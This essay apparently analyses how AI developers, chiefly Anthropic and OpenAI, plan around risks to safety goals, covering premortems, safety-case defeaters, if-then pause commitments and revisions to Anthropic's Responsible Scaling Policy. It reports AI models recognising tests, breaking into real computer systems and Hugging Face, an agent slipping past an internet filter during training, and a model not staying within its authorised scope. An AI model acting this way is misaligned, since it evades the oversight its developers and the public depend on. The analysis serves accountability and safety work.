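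Anthropic could still survive a pause. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month, and its cash at $131 billion. But customers mostly pay for what they use, while much of the computing bill stays the same however little Anthropic sells. So each month that Anthropic holds back a model, it loses sales without saving much.

Shareholders sometimes push for safety. At Meta, activist investors tried for years to raise concerns about children's safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A developer that names "investor pressure" as a risk should therefore say which decision it fears investors would influence, and in which direction.

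Suppliers can delay a safety goal by failing to deliver. Anthropic depends on chips made in Taiwan, where an earthquake or a conflict with China could stop production, and it rents computing power from companies that sell competing models. A chip shortage might slow the development of dangerous capabilities as well as safety work, so the net effect on safety is unclear.

The clearer danger comes from partners that a safeguard depends on. Anthropic says in its prospectus that identity checks on customers vary by sales channel, and that this could limit its ability to keep out malicious users. A goal that covered only Anthropic's own checks would miss customers who bought access through a partner with weaker ones. An outside firm that sets up a developer's tests could also leave a model connected to the real internet by mistake.

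Research may also be harder than the developer expected. Anthropic tells investors that models may recognise its tests, and calls this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (quoted in Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*). Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Davis's *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* quotes him alongside the pillar of the Public Benefit Report from which the article takes its title.

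Research difficulty is an outside risk even though the developer does the research. A developer controls how many people work on a problem, but not whether a solution exists or how long it takes to find. It should therefore name the particular result its plan needs, such as a test that models can't recognise, so that nobody can blame "research is hard" for a failure caused by too few staff.

### Assumption-based planning

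Researchers at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when many of the army's plans rested on a Soviet threat that was disappearing. A planner lists what has to be true for an existing plan to work. Most plans depend on dozens of assumptions, so the planner keeps only those that are "load-bearing" (the plan fails without them) and vulnerable (they could plausibly become false before the plan ends).

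For each remaining assumption, the planner chooses a signpost, RAND's term for an event or measurement that would show the assumption is starting to fail. The planner then adds shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for the case that it doesn't.

Anthropic's approach to legislation, for example, depends on the assumption that clear evidence of risks will arrive while there is still time to legislate. Amodei explains that the company first backed transparency laws because detailed rules written too early might miss the most important dangers. Transparency would produce evidence, and lawmakers could then write rules for the risks it made clear.

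A useful warning sign would have been a year in which models passed the available tests for a dangerous ability while experts still disagreed about the danger, which is roughly what happened with biological weapons. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which was a shaping action because better evidence would have made the assumption hold. A hedging action would have been to draft rules that work without clear evidence, such as safeguards that apply automatically above a certain test score.

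### The premortem

Assumption-based planning only works on assumptions that somebody has noticed. The premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007, is a way to find others. Before a project begins, its leader tells the team to imagine that it has failed completely. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down possible reasons. The leader collects one reason from each person in turn until all have been shared, and the team changes the plan to deal with the most serious problems.

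An engineer who doubts a plan may keep quiet at a launch meeting, but in a premortem the leader has asked for doubts. The evidence for premortems is modest. In a 1989 experiment, people thought of more reasons for an event when they were told to treat it as certain than when it was only possible, though more reasons aren't necessarily better ones. In a later study by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, students judged a plan for a flu epidemic, and those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who listed its pros and cons. Neither study shows that projects succeed more often after a premortem.

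Outsiders can also try to name the risks to a developer's mission. Reuters Breakingviews' *Η Anthropic μπορεί να βοηθήσει καλύτερα την ανθρωπότητα* (2026), a column published in Greek translation, gives three possible reasons Anthropic might fail in its mission. Rivalry with American and Chinese companies could cause it to fail, its concern for its model's welfare could conflict with serving people, and its founders, who largely decide what is good for humanity, could be wrong.

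Only the first of these is external. A developer that looks for outside risks will tend to find them and leave out its own mistakes, whereas in a premortem it tries to list every cause of failure. It is therefore best to do the premortem first and then sort the causes into external and internal.

### Defeaters in safety cases

Defeaters are better suited to claims about present risk than to goals with a target date. In a safety case, a defeater is something that would make a claim false even if the evidence for it is sound. The term comes from the philosopher John Pollock, who used it for facts that undo a reason for believing something.

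Suppose a developer claims that criminals can't get help with biological weapons from its model, and supports this with thousands of careful attacks on its filters, all of which failed. The tests may be flawless, but the claim would still be false in any of these cases:

- someone has stolen the weights and runs the model without filters
- a partner gives customers access that bypasses the filters
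- the filters are off for some group of users
- attackers split a dangerous question into harmless parts and put the answers together themselves

The third of these happened to Anthropic, with the contractors. Checking that the filters were running on all traffic would have revealed the gap, but no amount of extra testing would have, because the problem wasn't in the filters.

A related kind of defeater weakens the link between the evidence and the claim without showing that the claim is false. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the recorded good behaviour is real but is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

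Engineers who use defeaters write each one into the safety case beside the claim it threatens, then look for evidence that would rule it out. They keep the ones they can't rule out in the document, so a reader can see, for example, that six of eight known defeaters have been ruled out and which two remain. There may be a ninth that nobody has thought of, but a specific list is easier to criticise than a general statement that uncertainty exists.

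*What could be more topical on the EAF*, an Effective Altruism Forum post criticising Anthropic, shows what can happen when a company names a danger but not the evidence that would confirm it. In its early writings, Anthropic accepted that making AI safe might be extremely hard, and said it should sound the alarm if the evidence pointed that way. The critic finds that Anthropic has not clearly explained what evidence would lead it to stop. Without that explanation, its staff could disagree for years about whether the pessimistic case had come true.

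### One of Anthropic's goals, taken apart

Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It describes the work as a major hardening of its systems against attempts to compromise its models' weights and training, and says security depends on the weakest link. The table applies assumption-based planning to this goal. The assumptions, signs and actions in it are illustrations, not Anthropic's own.

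| What the goal assumes | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The models most worth stealing will arrive after the improvements | Anthropic concludes that its models meet, or soon will meet, its automated-research threshold | Announce within 30 days whether July 2027 is still early enough, and protect model weights first |
| The list covers the methods that attackers will use | A tester or a real intruder gets into any leading developer by a route the list doesn't cover | Add the route to the list and report that the list has grown |
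| Suppliers protect the computers that run the models | A supplier fails a security audit or reports an intrusion more than 72 hours late | Move the most capable models to another supplier |
| Commercial work won't take the engineers away | More than 20% of the planned working time goes to other projects in one quarter | Tell the board and publish the reason |
| Hiring checks keep out foreign agents | The company finds one employee with a false identity and access to sensitive systems | Recheck everyone with similar access and cut permanent access rights |

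The assumption about timing already looks doubtful. In the May version of the Roadmap, Anthropic called it plausible that its AI could, as soon as early 2027, fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. The list of security improvements, which was due in July, wasn't among the goals Anthropic expected to have mostly accomplished by early 2027.

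In November Anthropic told investors that it had met its automated-research threshold. Under the table's rule, it would have had to announce by early December whether the July date still made sense. It might have had a good answer, perhaps that it had already finished the most important improvements. Without such a rule, readers have to compare documents written for different audiences to notice the mismatch.

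The shift described in the row about engineers has happened before in reverse, when Anthropic postponed its trial of isolated networks to speed up work on this list. A product launch could just as easily take staff away from the list.

The table can also help a developer notice that its target date is overconfident. Suppose that each of the five assumptions independently has a 90% chance of holding. The chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so a developer could be fairly sure of each assumption and still face about a two-in-five chance that at least one will fail. The 59% is only a rough guide, because the risks are connected in practice and one broken assumption may only delay the goal. But if the developer published its estimates in the table, readers could see the basis for its overall forecast and dispute a single row instead of the whole plan.

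### What the public and investors read

No current document from Anthropic puts these elements together. The company spreads its outside risks over several texts, each with a different purpose.

Anthropic focuses on rivals in its Responsible Scaling Policy and on attackers in its Roadmap, where it warned in May that it could not promise "a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers because they keep adapting. This is an honest statement of an external risk, but Anthropic doesn't say what would lead it to conclude that the attackers were winning, or what it would do in that case.

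In the Public Benefit Report of October 2026, Daniela Amodei distinguishes what Anthropic controls from what it can achieve only with others. This is a useful start because it shows that Anthropic can't deliver a pillar such as universal safety practice backed by law on its own. A developer could go further and apply the distinction to each goal. For the pillar on law, it would name the legislatures it depends on and say what it needs from them and when their failure to act would force it to change its plan.

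Davis quotes a frank passage from the report about a problem with Anthropic's own safeguards, which stop attackers but also block defenders and researchers. Anthropic has ways to verify legitimate users, but a review can take days or weeks, and verification isn't yet available on some platforms and plans. This too could defeat a safety goal, since society's defences against biological and cyber threats improve more slowly if the people building them can't use the best tools. Anthropic could publish the average waiting time for a review and a target for reducing it.

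Investors receive a much longer list. Several risks in the prospectus don't appear in the May Roadmap at all:

- fixed computing bills that continue if sales slow
- cloud suppliers that favour their own models
- local opposition to data centres
- an accident at another company that turns the public against the whole industry
- harm so large that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover it

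Most of these risks belong in a safety document only if they threaten a safety goal. Opposition to data centres mainly threatens growth. An accident elsewhere might hurt Anthropic's shareholders yet bring the regulation that its policy goals call for. But the Roadmap should tell readers about fixed bills and competing suppliers, because these directly affect whether the company could afford to hold back a model or move one away from an insecure data centre.

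The Roadmap's most important omission is Anthropic's commercial reason to speed up AI development. By Zvi's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this doesn't succeed. The Roadmap promises a policy framework on the pace of AI development. That promise and the statement to investors may both be sincere, since Anthropic wants a slower pace for the whole industry and says it won't slow down alone. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic described a slowdown as potentially helpful if other developers around the world agreed and someone could enforce it. Someone judging the pace goal needs to know that Anthropic thinks its business depends on speeding up unless those conditions hold.

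The prospectus covers more kinds of risk than the Roadmap, but it isn't a better safety document. Anthropic wrote it under legal liability, as The State of AI points out, which gives the company a reason to be complete, but it focuses on risks to the value of the shares. For example, Anthropic treats break-ins by its own models as a danger to its "reputation and brand, business, financial condition, and results of operations", in a passage quoted in NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*. Zvi also thinks that Anthropic plays down the danger to humanity in the filing, mentioning it only briefly and impersonally. The prospectus doesn't tell investors how likely any of the risks is or what Anthropic would do about it.

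OpenAI and Google DeepMind also name the risk from rivals in their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones. OpenAI's April 2025 framework comes closer to assumption-based planning. It allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to acknowledge any such change publicly. Outsiders can see a release, so they could check whether the condition had been met, although they might disagree about which safeguards are comparable.

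### Does naming a risk prepare an excuse?

The main objection to publishing outside risks is that a developer could miss every goal and point to a warning. A safety document written like Anthropic's prospectus would allow this. In the prospectus, Anthropic writes, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose" (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). The company gives 93 pages of possible reasons, so almost any failure will match one of them.

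Developers do attribute failures to outside or accidental causes. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", meaning that the tests had been set up wrongly. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, as Zvi notes. Bad test settings and bad behaviour by a model can both contribute to one incident, but Anthropic encouraged readers to consider only the settings.

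Supporters of naming risks can reply that companies will offer excuses anyway, and that an excuse stated in advance is harder to broaden later. If Anthropic had listed badly configured tests as a risk in January, and given "a model reaches a real system during a test" as the sign that the risk had occurred, it would also have had to say what it would conclude about the model if that happened, so it couldn't have chosen the more comfortable explanation afterwards.

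How much a sign helps outsiders judge a developer's explanation depends on how much more often it appears when the explanation is true than when it is false. Suppose a developer misses a security goal and blames a supplier. Before checking for the sign, outsiders think supplier failure and poor management by the developer are equally likely. The developer had chosen "supply problems" as the sign. Some supply problem nearly always occurs, so the sign appears in 90% of cases where a supplier is to blame and in 80% of cases where one isn't. Seeing it should raise the outsiders' estimate that the supplier was to blame only from 50% to 53%.

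If the sign were "essential equipment arrives more than 60 days late", it might appear in 90% of cases where the supplier is to blame and only 10% of the others, so seeing it should raise the estimate to 90%. A warning that competition may intensify resembles the weaker sign, since competition in AI intensifies almost every year. The release of a named class of rival model without a named safeguard is much more informative.

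The sign must also be something the developer can't trigger itself. If a developer releases a more powerful model and a rival hurries to match it, the developer is partly responsible for the rival's haste. That haste would be a strange excuse for missing a safety goal. Developers could list, alongside the sign, what they will do to avoid causing the event.

Even a clear sign that an outside event happened doesn't prove that it caused the failure. A supplier's late delivery explains little if the project was already a year behind. The developer therefore needs intermediate deadlines for the work it controls. If it had met them all when the equipment failed to arrive, the late delivery is a strong excuse.

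A short list also helps. Readers learn more from five or six risks that could defeat the goal than from 93 pages of risks. Such a list leaves out most causes of failure, so if the goal fails for one of those reasons, the developer has to admit that its planning missed something.

### What attackers could learn

Publishing some warning signs would help the people they are meant to catch. If Anthropic announced that it investigates whenever someone copies more than a certain amount of data, a thief would copy slightly less. An enemy could also trigger a published rule on purpose. If a developer promised to shut down a project after finding one spy, a hostile state could stop the project by letting one of its agents be caught.

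Naming the type of risk is much safer than publishing the details. Anthropic has said publicly that spies might apply for jobs under false names, which intelligence services already knew. Most signs about rivals, governments and investors are also safe to name because they are public events. For security goals, a developer could publish the assumption and the general kind of sign while keeping exact limits, weak points and some of the actions secret.

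News that a sign has appeared can show attackers where a defence is failing, so the developer could wait to report it until the problem is fixed. A fixed maximum delay would stop the developer from putting off the report for years. Delayed reporting already happens with misuse. In September 2026, Anthropic described abuse of its models by spyware vendors, state-sponsored groups and others that it had found between December 2025 and August 2026, according to WDBO.

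A developer that keeps a sign secret could rewrite it after missing its goal and use it as an excuse. A standard technique from cryptography can prevent this. The developer adds a long random number to the secret text, runs the result through a public formula, and publishes the short code that comes out. Nobody can work out the text from the code. Later the developer shows the text and the number to a trusted examiner, who runs the formula again. If a single word has changed, the codes won't match. The examiner still has to judge whether the sign was sensible, but can be sure that the developer chose it before the goal failed.

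## Should a developer commit in advance to what it will do if a goal fails?

A developer can choose its warning signs honestly and still do nothing when one appears. Some researchers therefore want developers to announce their response beforehand. A pre-committed response of this kind has four parts:

- **A trigger:** the event that calls for action, such as outside testers beating the biological weapons filters twice in a month
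- **An action:** what the developer will then do, such as withdrawing the model from general sale
- **A deadline:** how soon it will act, such as within 72 hours
- **A decider:** the person who rules on whether the trigger has occurred

If a company waits for its safety filters to fail before choosing its response, customers will already be using the model and a rival's launch may be a week away, so the company will find it easy to believe that the failure isn't serious. But a company that chooses early knows less, and might have to withdraw a model that hospitals rely on because of a flaw that engineers could fix in an hour.

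Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, argued for them in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. The "tripwire" in his main example is the point where a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer could then offer the model only in ways that reliably kept such advice from a determined user, and would have to store the weights where terrorists were highly unlikely to get them. If it couldn't do both, it shouldn't deploy the model or even keep it.

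Karnofsky thought that people who disagreed about AI could agree on committing in advance. Those who expect dangerous models soon would get protections soon, and those who think such models will never arrive would lose little beyond the cost of some tests. A developer could also plan backwards from the tripwire and hire enough security staff before reaching it.

The tripwire is difficult to test. The ideal experiment would give novices a model and see whether they could build the weapon, but nobody can run that experiment. Developers use easier tests instead, and Karnofsky suggests responding when a model gets near the tripwire, before it has clearly crossed it. This is safer, but people can argue for a long time about what counts as near.

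### Why a promise to pause is hard to keep

Suppose a developer has promised to pause, and pausing would lose it 10 units through lower sales and ground lost to rivals, after subtracting its own benefit from lower risk. Breaking the promise would lose it 4 units through reduced trust. If the developer considers only its own losses, it will break the promise.

| Situation | Cost of pausing | Cost of breaking the promise | Cheaper choice |
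|---|---|---|---|
| The developer risks only its reputation | 10 | 4 | Break it |
| Outside penalties add 6 | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| Outside penalties add 8 | 10 | 12 | Pause |
| Rivals pause too | 3 | 4 | Pause |

The developer will therefore keep its promise only if outside penalties add at least 6, or if rivals also pause and this reduces its loss from pausing to below 4. Penalties could include fines, cancelled contracts or valued staff resigning.

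Penalties also have to be larger if outsiders might not notice the breach. With a 50% chance of detection, the developer's expected loss is only half of the total, so the outside penalty would have to rise from 6 to 16.

A developer can also change the promise before the trigger occurs. If rewriting it would lose 2 units of trust and breaking it would lose 4, the promise is only as strong as the threat of losing 2. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. A rule that weaker terms take effect only after six months would make it much harder for a developer to escape a promise just before it becomes hard to keep.

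### How a costly trigger discourages honesty

A developer may also avoid a burdensome promise by never announcing that it has reached the trigger. Suppose that announcing it means a pause that would lose the developer 10 units. If the developer says nothing, there is a 30% chance that outsiders find out later, in which case it would lose 12. Its average loss from silence is 3.6, much less than 10. If the required response meant losing only 3, the developer would do better to be honest.

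This doesn't require anyone to lie, because staff can choose a different test or baseline, or ask for more data. Anthropic's automated-research threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In an August 2026 report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July, but METR also found that the public report understated the acceleration. That doesn't show that Anthropic understated it on purpose. But if reaching a factor of 2 had meant an expensive pause, outsiders would have had good reason to question a figure that fell only 0.03 short.

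A milder response can reduce risk more than a strict one if the developer is more likely to admit that it has reached the trigger. Suppose a full pause would remove 90% of a risk, but the developer would admit to reaching the trigger only 20% of the time. Promising a pause would then remove 18% of the risk on average. A milder response that removes 40% of the risk, from a developer that admits to the trigger 80% of the time, would remove 32%. But if the milder response removes only 10% of the risk, the average falls to 8%, which is less than the promise of a full pause would remove. Much of the argument over Anthropic's policy depends on which of these cases is more realistic.

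### What Anthropic promised and what it changed

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of its models if it became able to build them faster than it could meet their safety requirements (Zvi reprints the passage). According to GovAI, the policy made a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic gave the example of a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would help to stop them.

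Version 2, from October 2024, kept the promise but widened the exception. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little risk. If it did lower its requirements, it would acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

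In March 2025, Anthropic dropped another promise, which was to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. Anthropic explains in the changelog that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups and that the rule added needless complexity. Anthropic moved up to its third safety level two months later.

Version 3, from February 2026, removed the language that implied a pause. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start with strong protections, which it could lower if rivals lagged behind. Now it starts with weaker ones and promises stronger ones only if rivals match them or if it has a clear lead. An appendix on competitors sets out the conditions. Its promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated-research threshold.

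| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Version 2 | Version 3.4, for highly capable models |
|---|---|---|
| At least one has a comparable model, or soon will, without strong protections | May lower its safeguards, if it acknowledges the danger and argues for regulation | No promise to delay |
| All those with comparable models have strong protections | Required safeguards or a pause | Match or exceed them, and delay until it does |
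| None will soon have a comparable model | Required safeguards or a pause | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it can or until it loses its lead |
| It can't tell | Required safeguards or a pause | No promise to delay |

The last row may be the most important, because Anthropic says in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Under version 2 it needed evidence about its rivals before it could do less, whereas under version 3 it needs "clear" or "strong" evidence about them before it has to do more.

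The delay Anthropic promises if it is ahead would also be limited, usually to a few months at most. It ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead, and according to Mathur, Amodei says that leading US developers are often only a few months apart.

Anthropic's third promise in the appendix is that if a rival adopts a significantly better protection, and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so. It won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover, but outsiders can't tell from this when to expect a pause.

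### The argument over version 3

Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original promises. According to Zvi's summary, Karnofsky's main defence of the change is that nobody yet understands the risks well enough to choose binding commitments wisely. A company may therefore bind itself to the wrong thing, as Karnofsky thinks Anthropic sometimes did.

GovAI reports two more of Karnofsky's arguments. The first is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, since this could trigger very costly protections or a pause. The second is that some of the protections a strict policy would require don't exist. Karnofsky says SL5, the highest level of security on RAND's scale, isn't currently possible. A company that promised it would have to stop until it became possible, while its rivals carried on.

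In his 2024 paper, Karnofsky gave the formula that if a model has a dangerous ability, protections must be in place, and "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development". The formula didn't mention rivals. But he also presented voluntary promises as a trial run for regulation, and he suggested an escape clause for cases where a developer without such promises was close to building a more capable model. He can fairly say that he never relied on one company pausing alone, but a reader who knew only the formula would have expected a pause.

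Zvi accepts much of the case for abandoning the old promises. He thinks Anthropic was never going to keep them, and he thanks the company for saying so openly and in advance. But he also thinks it broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for developers and governments to trust one another, even if the reasons for breaking them were good.

Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic on the forum LessWrong, holds a similar position. He calls Anthropic's old policy "obviously unworkable" and says the company should never have published it. He would like Anthropic to stop building larger models and campaign for a general pause, but he thinks stopping because of the policy would look like self-sabotage. He still wants people who break promises held to account.

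The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had made a promise. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, as Ulysses had his crew bind him to the mast. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic once told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear", and accused him of not having read the policy. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy set clear conditions, not that they would never change.

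The written policy always allowed changes, so this defence is literally correct. But an outsider deciding whether to work for Anthropic or oppose it needed to know what the company would do when a commitment became hard to keep. Another LessWrong critic, Ruben Bloom, sees a pattern. He says that in 2022 Anthropic staff reassured him that the company wouldn't advance the frontier of AI capabilities. It later did, and staff then pointed to the policy as the reason to trust the company.

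Anthropic's side also had support outside the company. The researcher known as davidad argues that voluntary slowdowns made sense in 2024, when they might have led to an international agreement, but that this outcome is no longer plausible. Sam Bowman of Anthropic agreed, writing that the company had misjudged how policy and coordination would develop. He thinks the new commitments still carry some weight because outsiders can verify more of them.

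Zvi worries most that "you should see the other guys" could now excuse almost any release. This somewhat overstates the policy, since the appendix requires a delay when Anthropic has a clear lead, but Anthropic decides whether it has one. In his second essay on the policy, Zvi calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

He also thinks the change weakens the case for outside testing. Supporters of if-then commitments expected organisations such as METR to measure dangerous abilities, and developers to promise in advance how they would respond to the results. Without that promise, people can still learn from a worrying test result, but nobody has to act on it.

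GovAI started out critical and became more positive. It sees three choices that Anthropic had:

- keep the promise and really pause, at the cost of falling behind
- keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to claim that its own model added little risk
- drop the promise, explain why and offer more transparency

It prefers the last of these, partly because it had never thought a pause likely. But it acknowledges that something would be lost. A company that stopped a profitable model would show everyone that it took the danger seriously, and this might be enough to make others act. A report that called the risk unacceptable while defending the release would not have the same effect.

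GovAI also asks why Anthropic didn't replace the promise with less demanding ones, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for every model above a stated level of ability. This is a good objection, because Karnofsky's arguments against promises that could stop the company for years hardly apply to paying a few salaries or holding a board meeting.

Both sides can be right in terms of the earlier example. Karnofsky argues in effect that a company would lose 10 by pausing and 4 by breaking its promise, so it is better to admit that the promise won't hold. The critics add that each broken promise leaves the company with less trust to lose. If it would lose only 2 by breaking the next promise, its promises are believable only when it would lose less than 2 by keeping them.

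### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, but under stricter conditions. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

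OpenAI's clause resembles version 2 of Anthropic's policy, because strong safeguards are the default and OpenAI needs evidence before it can lower them. It is better than Anthropic's old clause in setting a minimum for the safeguards that remain, but that minimum could be very low. If a rival releases a dangerous model with no safeguards, almost any filter would be more protective, and only the condition on overall risk, which OpenAI judges itself, would prevent a large reduction.

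OpenAI may soon rewrite its current safety rules. Axios published *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

### When the triggers came

#### Anthropic's stronger protections, May 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had committed to this response in advance. Since version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had required itself to make the case that a new model was far enough from each threshold. It couldn't do so for biological weapons, so the stronger protections applied even though it hadn't shown that the model was dangerous.

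Eight days earlier, Anthropic had made the security requirement easier to meet. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders or state-compromised insiders. The previous version had excluded only the most sophisticated state-compromised insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. This reasoning is plausible, but the timing raises suspicion.

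Anthropic also gave up relatively little to keep the promise. Keeping it took a lot of engineering work, but the company still released the model. The episode therefore shows that a company will build the safeguards it promised, but not that it will give up a launch when they aren't ready.

#### OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, at which its framework requires safeguards to cover development as well as release. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI had promised this kind of response, and it acted more than three weeks before formally placing Astra at the Critical level on 1 September.

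OpenAI improvised its other pauses. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of this type on hold until 28 August. The framework's thresholds concern what a model can do and don't prescribe a two-week pause after a break-in.

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as quoted in the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, but it did not say how it would measure that confidence.

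Later that month OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. This decision also went beyond the published thresholds, since OpenAI's three tracked areas cover dangerous abilities and not whether a model stays within its limits.

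These cases support Karnofsky's argument, because OpenAI gave up valuable time without having promised to. But OpenAI was improvising and hadn't published a test for restarting, so if it resumed training, outsiders would have no way to judge whether it had fixed the problem or lost patience.

#### Anthropic's research threshold, November 2026

Anthropic declared in stages that it had met its automated-research threshold. On 26 October it told investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says the company also warned that it might soon meet the threshold and was considering changing its policy to preserve human control over AI development.

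METR published its study of Anthropic's pace on 5 November. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that progress had roughly doubled and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its best guess was that most of the acceleration came from AI itself, though it cautioned that the speed-up might be limited to well-specified tasks.

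Zvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had not worked on the study, wrote after reading it that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Anthropic agreed on 10 November, though it relied on its expectations for future models, which its policy allows.

The declaration was therefore faithful to the text. The required response is harder to assess, because the policy lists work to do at this threshold but sets no deadline for it. By 10 November, Anthropic had finished some of the list and not the rest:

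| Planned response | Position on 10 November |
|---|---|
| Ambitious security research | Two projects "broadly achieved" by 30 September |
| Internal red-teaming that beats the bug bounty | Completed on 6 October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* |
| Systematic alignment assessments | Carried out, but with less testing of the methods than planned |
| "Eyes on everything" records of AI development | Due on 1 January 2027 |
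| Published findings with outside review | METR had reviewed parts of the August report |

The missing central records matter a great deal because they are Anthropic's main planned answer to a risk it described to investors. Anthropic told them that as Claude speeds up the company's work, it may lose sight of processes that people then struggle to understand and control. The trigger came before the records were due. By the logic of version 2, missing protections would have meant a pause, but under version 3 Anthropic said that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

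Supporters of version 3 could point to the declaration as a success. Anthropic announced that it had reached a very serious threshold, and it might not have announced this if doing so had forced it to stop. This fits Karnofsky's argument about honesty. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares, and leaving such a fact out of a prospectus could have brought lawsuits. One case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

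The company also announced it where few people would look. Zinner found no separate notice in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest entry was still the August report. Anthropic did not explain in the filing which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

Anthropic could also say more about its appendix on rivals. The appendix applies to highly capable models that the company has built or "will imminently develop", and treating a threshold as met because of future models seems to come close to that. Anthropic has promised to delay until it can make a strong argument for safety if no rival will soon have such a model, but it has promised no delay if a rival without strong protections will soon have one. OpenAI's claim to be making strong progress towards an automated researcher makes a clear lead hard to prove, but Anthropic should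 still say which case it thinks it is in.

#### The delayed training run

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company had raised the safety and security standards it required before starting. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects and was now moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur. Amodei said neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay.

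The six-week delay was improvised too, although the policy permits it. The appendix doesn't promise such a delay, and Amodei presented it as voluntary rather than as a response to a trigger. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. As with OpenAI's pauses, the company decides how much progress is enough.

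The delay counts against the most cynical view of version 3. In April, Zvi promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. It is debatable whether a delay of at least six weeks qualifies. Amodei calls it substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are only months apart, but Anthropic could keep selling its existing models throughout.

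Anthropic's new 14-day wait before it uses a frontier model for research on later models comes closer to a response committed to in advance, because the trigger, action and length are all fairly clear. Work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. But Amodei recommends that the industry wait 60 to 90 days, and he describes Anthropic's wait as an experiment.

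### Designs between a vague goal and a promise to stop

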